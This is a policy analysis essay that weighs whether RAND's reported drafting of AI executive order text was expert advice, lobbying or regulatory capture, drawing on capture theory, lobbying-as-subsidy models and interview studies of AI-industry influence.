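
RAND's work on the order was probably both expert advice and lobbying in the everyday sense, and the evidence that it amounted to regulatory capture is weak. The labels can overlap because advice and lobbying are activities, while capture is a possible result of either.

### What the terms mean

Expert advice is information or analysis that helps officials make a decision, whichever way they decide. A researcher who works out how many companies a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover is giving expert advice. Lobbying is contacting officials to get them to make a particular decision. The same researcher would be lobbying if they urged the White House to adopt that threshold, even if they were unpaid and had good reasons. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers only some contacts of this kind. Writing draft text nearly always involves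 both, because the writer has to choose what the rule will require.

Capture is harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward an industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- State what the public interest was, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
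- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest.
- Show that the special interest meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

This standard requires more than showing that an industry gained from a rule or had a motive to want it. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the federal commission that regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railroads' point of view. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Critics of RAND use Jason Matheny's 2017 speech about influencing government in much the same way.

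The definition refers to industry, but Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests can capture a regulation, including activists who value safety more than the public does. Critics could therefore argue that AI companies shaped the order through RAND, or that donors worried about catastrophe did.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly give research, political intelligence and labor to legislators who already agree with them, and who then do more of what they already wanted to do. On this account, lobbying is usually not an exchange of money for votes or an effort to change an official's mind, as many people imagine. Serlin and You (2026), who study trade policy, likewise write that the idea of lobbying as an exchange fits poorly with much of the evidence.

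The argument starts from legislators' limited time. They care about many subjects and have to work on a subject to influence it, while lobbyists specialize in one. Suppose a policymaker spends 40% of working time on AI, and a think tank supplies ten days' worth of finished work on it. In the simplest version of the model, AI policy gains only four days of work overall (40% of ten), because the policymaker shifts six days of their own time to other subjects. Lobbyists therefore gain the most by helping their strongest allies, who will put most of the saved time back into the shared cause.

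Help has a larger effect when it arrives only as the policymaker also works on the subject. For small amounts of help, each donated day then adds about *s* + *σ*(1 − *s*) days of work on the subject, where *σ* measures how willing the policymaker is to trade progress on one subject for progress on another. If *s* is 40% and *σ* is 1, ten donated days add ten days of work on AI. If *σ* is 1.5, they add 13, and other subjects lose three.

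Hall and Deardorff were writing about members of Congress, who have to win elections. White House aides do not, but they are also short of time, and several of the predictions fit RAND well. Hall and Deardorff predict that groups with useful expertise get access even if they have no campaign money to offer, and that officials often contact them first. They also predict that lobbyists try to change minds mainly when an undecided legislator faces a close public vote, and an executive order involves no vote.

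The theory also explains how access can be unfair even when nobody behaves badly. An official who accepts help from an ally isn't tempted to betray anyone, but causes with well-funded allies get more done than causes without them. Even the official may not know which work was left undone. RAND's text could have freed White House staff to work on civil rights, or getting the text through agency review could have left them less time for that work.

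### How AI companies influence policy

In January and February 2024, soon after the Politico story, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts they interviewed were current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewers presented a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

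| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or otherwise influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
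| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence through the press | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three interviews covered the use of regulation against competitors. One economist dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry in a business where a single training run might cost a billion dollars. The researchers did not choose the 17 experts at random, so the interviews show what informed people thought in early 2024, not how often each channel of influence worked.

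The study is also closely connected to RAND. Its lead author, Kevin Wei, was a RAND fellow, and it was a project of the technology and security center that Jeff Alstott directed. Unnamed "RAND supporters" paid for it with gifts. The paper discloses all this. Its scope is a bigger problem for judging the order, because the study examines harmful influence by companies but not by other special interests, such as philanthropists. It is therefore more useful for assessing the charge against AI companies than the charge against RAND's donors.

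Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often attempts to frame the debate or get around the law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an attempt to influence policy supports a case for capture only if it plausibly helped turn policy against the public interest.

### Four questions about RAND's help

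| Question | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the contact? | RAND says policymakers did | Consistent with advice, but also with lobbying of allies |
| Whose interest did the text serve? | It matched the safety concerns of RAND's leaders and donors, and cost large AI companies little | Lobbying for a cause, with little sign of an industry's control |
| Would officials have done the same anyway? | Some already favored rules based on compute, and others had proposed similar measures | RAND may have affected speed and detail more than direction |
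| Did others have equal access? | Companies and civil rights groups met the White House, but RAND reportedly supplied drafts | Possibly unequal access to the writing itself |

RAND told Fox News that its researchers were answering requests. A request makes it less likely that RAND pressed its advice on the government, but it doesn't show that the official wanted neutral advice, because officials call the lobbyists they agree with, if Hall and Deardorff are right. It would help to know whether the official asked other organizations too, and whether RAND presented the arguments against the reporting provisions as well as for them.

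RAND's spokesperson also said that RAND does not approach AI mainly as an "existential threat". That may be true of its research as a whole, which covers many subjects, but its help with the order reportedly concerned mainly Section 4, the part closest to the donors' interest in catastrophic risk.

### The case for capture

The most persuasive case for capture rests on funding and personal ties, without alleging a bribe or a secret instruction. Six months before the order, a funder whose main donor owned part of Anthropic gave RAND money to spend as Matheny chose. Matheny's staff then reportedly sent drafts to the White House, where his former colleagues worked, and the order adopted a threshold he had suggested to Congress. Throughout, both the funder and RAND had people with a role in overseeing Anthropic.

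Large companies could also gain from rules that barely affected them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do. They avoid new spending, while their competitors have to catch up. Section 4.2 fits this pattern because it made developers report on testing and security measures that the largest companies had already promised.

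A critic could also argue that this happened more than once. Matheny and Ben Buchanan came to the White House from a Georgetown center that the same funder supported, and Buchanan helped restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those controls. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which officials come to think like the industry they regulate, perhaps without realizing it. A small group of people with the same training, funder and beliefs about computing power could have influenced officials in this way.

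The case for regulatory capture is weakest on evidence that the industry itself acted. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, Senator Cruz calls RAND's work on the order "unsurprising" because RAND had ties to companies that benefited. This is an argument from motive, and Cruz gives no example of Anthropic or OpenAI asking RAND to propose anything. Carpenter and Moss require the same evidence of deliberate action for cultural capture as for any other kind. Buchanan was already arguing that policy should focus on computing power in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded.

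### The case against capture

Matheny publicly stated his views on regulating AI a month before Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND. He also had long experience with the subject. According to the House's *Jason Matheny Biography*, he had worked for Oxford University and the World Bank before he led the research agency for US intelligence. Officials had good reason to consult RAND, which he led.

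The funder did not commission the text, as far as the public record shows, and the White House made the final decisions. Alstott had proposed a government power to hold back unsafe models, but the order left it out. That power was close to a license, so it was the part most likely to protect established companies. If an AI company was using RAND to keep out competitors, it did not get the measure that would have helped it most.

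The charge of regulatory capture is stronger if the special interest is the donors rather than the industry. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting its grants to affect policy, and the order moved in the direction it favored. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, whether this was capture then depends on whether the reporting provisions worked against the public interest.

The reporting provisions look worthwhile on a rough calculation. At $500 an hour, the Commerce Department's estimate of the reporting time comes to $2.5 million a year for all the companies together. The reports would pay for themselves if they helped officials cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by one in 40,000 ($2.5 million ÷ $100 billion). But this leaves out the risk that hackers would steal the reports and the possibility that reporting would lead to heavier rules. A critic who expects either could reasonably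 conclude that the provisions aren't worthwhile.

Carpenter and Moss also mention a democratic measure of the public interest, the repeated choices of voters and their representatives, but it gives no clearer answer. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump won. But California then adopted the same threshold, and Trump himself brought back a voluntary form of federal review. Much of the argument over capture is therefore about whether the reporting provisions were good policy, and publishing RAND's drafts would not settle that.

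### The selection problem

A donor can change what officials hear without changing anyone's mind or telling researchers what to say. Suppose 100 researchers work on AI policy and 20 of them sincerely believe catastrophic risk should come first. A donor who shares that view pays for 20 new positions and fills them with people who already hold it sincerely. Of the 120 researchers officials can now consult, 40 hold this view, so their share has risen from a fifth to a third.

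The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies doing the same thing, by supporting academics whose real convictions "happen to line up with theirs". The usual safeguards do little about this. Rules against donor interference don't apply because the donor doesn't interfere, and peer reviewers check whether a study is sound without considering why other studies went unfunded.

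*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this pattern in comments on proposed federal rules. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments did. When such nonprofits commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was also closer to what the company had written. The nonprofits may have believed what they wrote, but a regulator could easily have mistaken their comments for independent support.

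RAND's case differs because its donor was a foundation with a cause rather than a company defending its profits, although the foundation's main donor also owned part of an AI company. Choosing whom to fund is also hard to condemn in itself, since every foundation does it, and a free-market foundation that hires critics of regulation has the same effect in the other direction. The problem is greater when one donor pays for much of a small field, as Open Philanthropy did for research on catastrophic AI risk in 2023, because officials who consulted several experts could have been hearing from people who all depended on that donor.

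### What access did companies and civil rights groups have?

AI companies had the most direct access. Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023, and the White House negotiated the July commitments with the companies. They also had far more people in Washington. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

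Civil rights groups could reach senior officials too. Biden met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July. The groups also had allies inside the government, because the White House science office had already published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order told the White House budget office to set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. But the groups did not get a reporting duty on private companies like the one in Section 4.2.

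Meetings are a poor measure of influence over wording. RAND reportedly supplied drafts, which could have mattered more than an hour with the vice president. Companies or civil rights groups may also have sent text, so a fair comparison would require everyone's drafts. Unlike RAND and the civil rights groups, the companies could also bargain by promising to change how they built AI.

### Why think tanks can have so much influence

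Few officials in 2023 understood how developers trained large models, so the White House had to get some of its expertise from outside. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the usual problem with this: policymakers who recognize gaps in their knowledge turn to dominant technology companies that have a stake in the answer. A think tank is an alternative, but it has its own donors and opinions.

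Finished text is more valuable when officials are in a hurry. An aide who receives a definition, a threshold and a legal basis can start agency review that day, but has to turn a 60-page study into a rule first. Whoever writes the first draft also decides what everyone else will argue about. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal exists may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Agencies can comment on a draft executive order, but most outsiders never see one before the president signs it.

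Matheny and Alstott had both worked in government, so they knew what text for an executive order should look like and whom to send it to. When specialists move into government, as Buchanan did, the government gets skills it has trouble hiring, but their former colleagues also get someone inside who knows and trusts them.

This kind of access depends on who is in power. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the delay and softening of Trump's June order as further evidence that technology executives have great influence over the White House. Policymaking did not become more open when the White House changed allies. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape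 behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a process with many confidential details.

### Possible remedies and their costs

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter stress that capture varies in degree. A mildly captured rule can still do more good than harm, so they prefer to limit special interests' influence where possible rather than abolish the regulation. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society.

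When the president signs an order, the White House could publish any text it received from outsiders and name the writers and their funders. This would have answered most of the factual questions about RAND. But officials might take advice by telephone to avoid a record, and researchers might become less frank. Publication also wouldn't help groups that can't afford to write a draft. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry.

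With more experts on staff, the government could write its own technical rules and depend less on text from outsiders. Ten specialists at a full cost of $250,000 each would come to $2.5 million a year, but AI companies can pay such people several times as much. New staff may also come from the same companies and research centers, and bring the same assumptions. The former congressional staffer thought that more technical staff sometimes made Congress less likely to adopt the strictest rules. Recent policy has reduced the government's expertise instead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in 2026 that cuts had "wiped out decades of in-house expertise" on cybersecurity threats.

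A 30-day comment period on draft executive orders would let startups, civil rights groups and rival think tanks respond to the wording. It would also delay urgent measures and give opponents time to organize. Companies with large legal teams would probably send the longest comments, so officials would need enough staff to read them critically.

Public grants or a pool of many donors would make AI policy research less dependent on one foundation. Someone would still have to choose which researchers to fund, and a government funding its own critics may be tempted to pick mild ones.

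A waiting period before former officials could advise their old offices would weaken personal networks, but it would also keep out some of the few people with the right knowledge, so a narrower rule may be better. Anyone who sends proposed text to the White House could attach a page listing relevant funders and outside posts. In October 2023, RAND's page would have listed Open Philanthropy's gifts and Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust, and it would have taken less than an hour to write.
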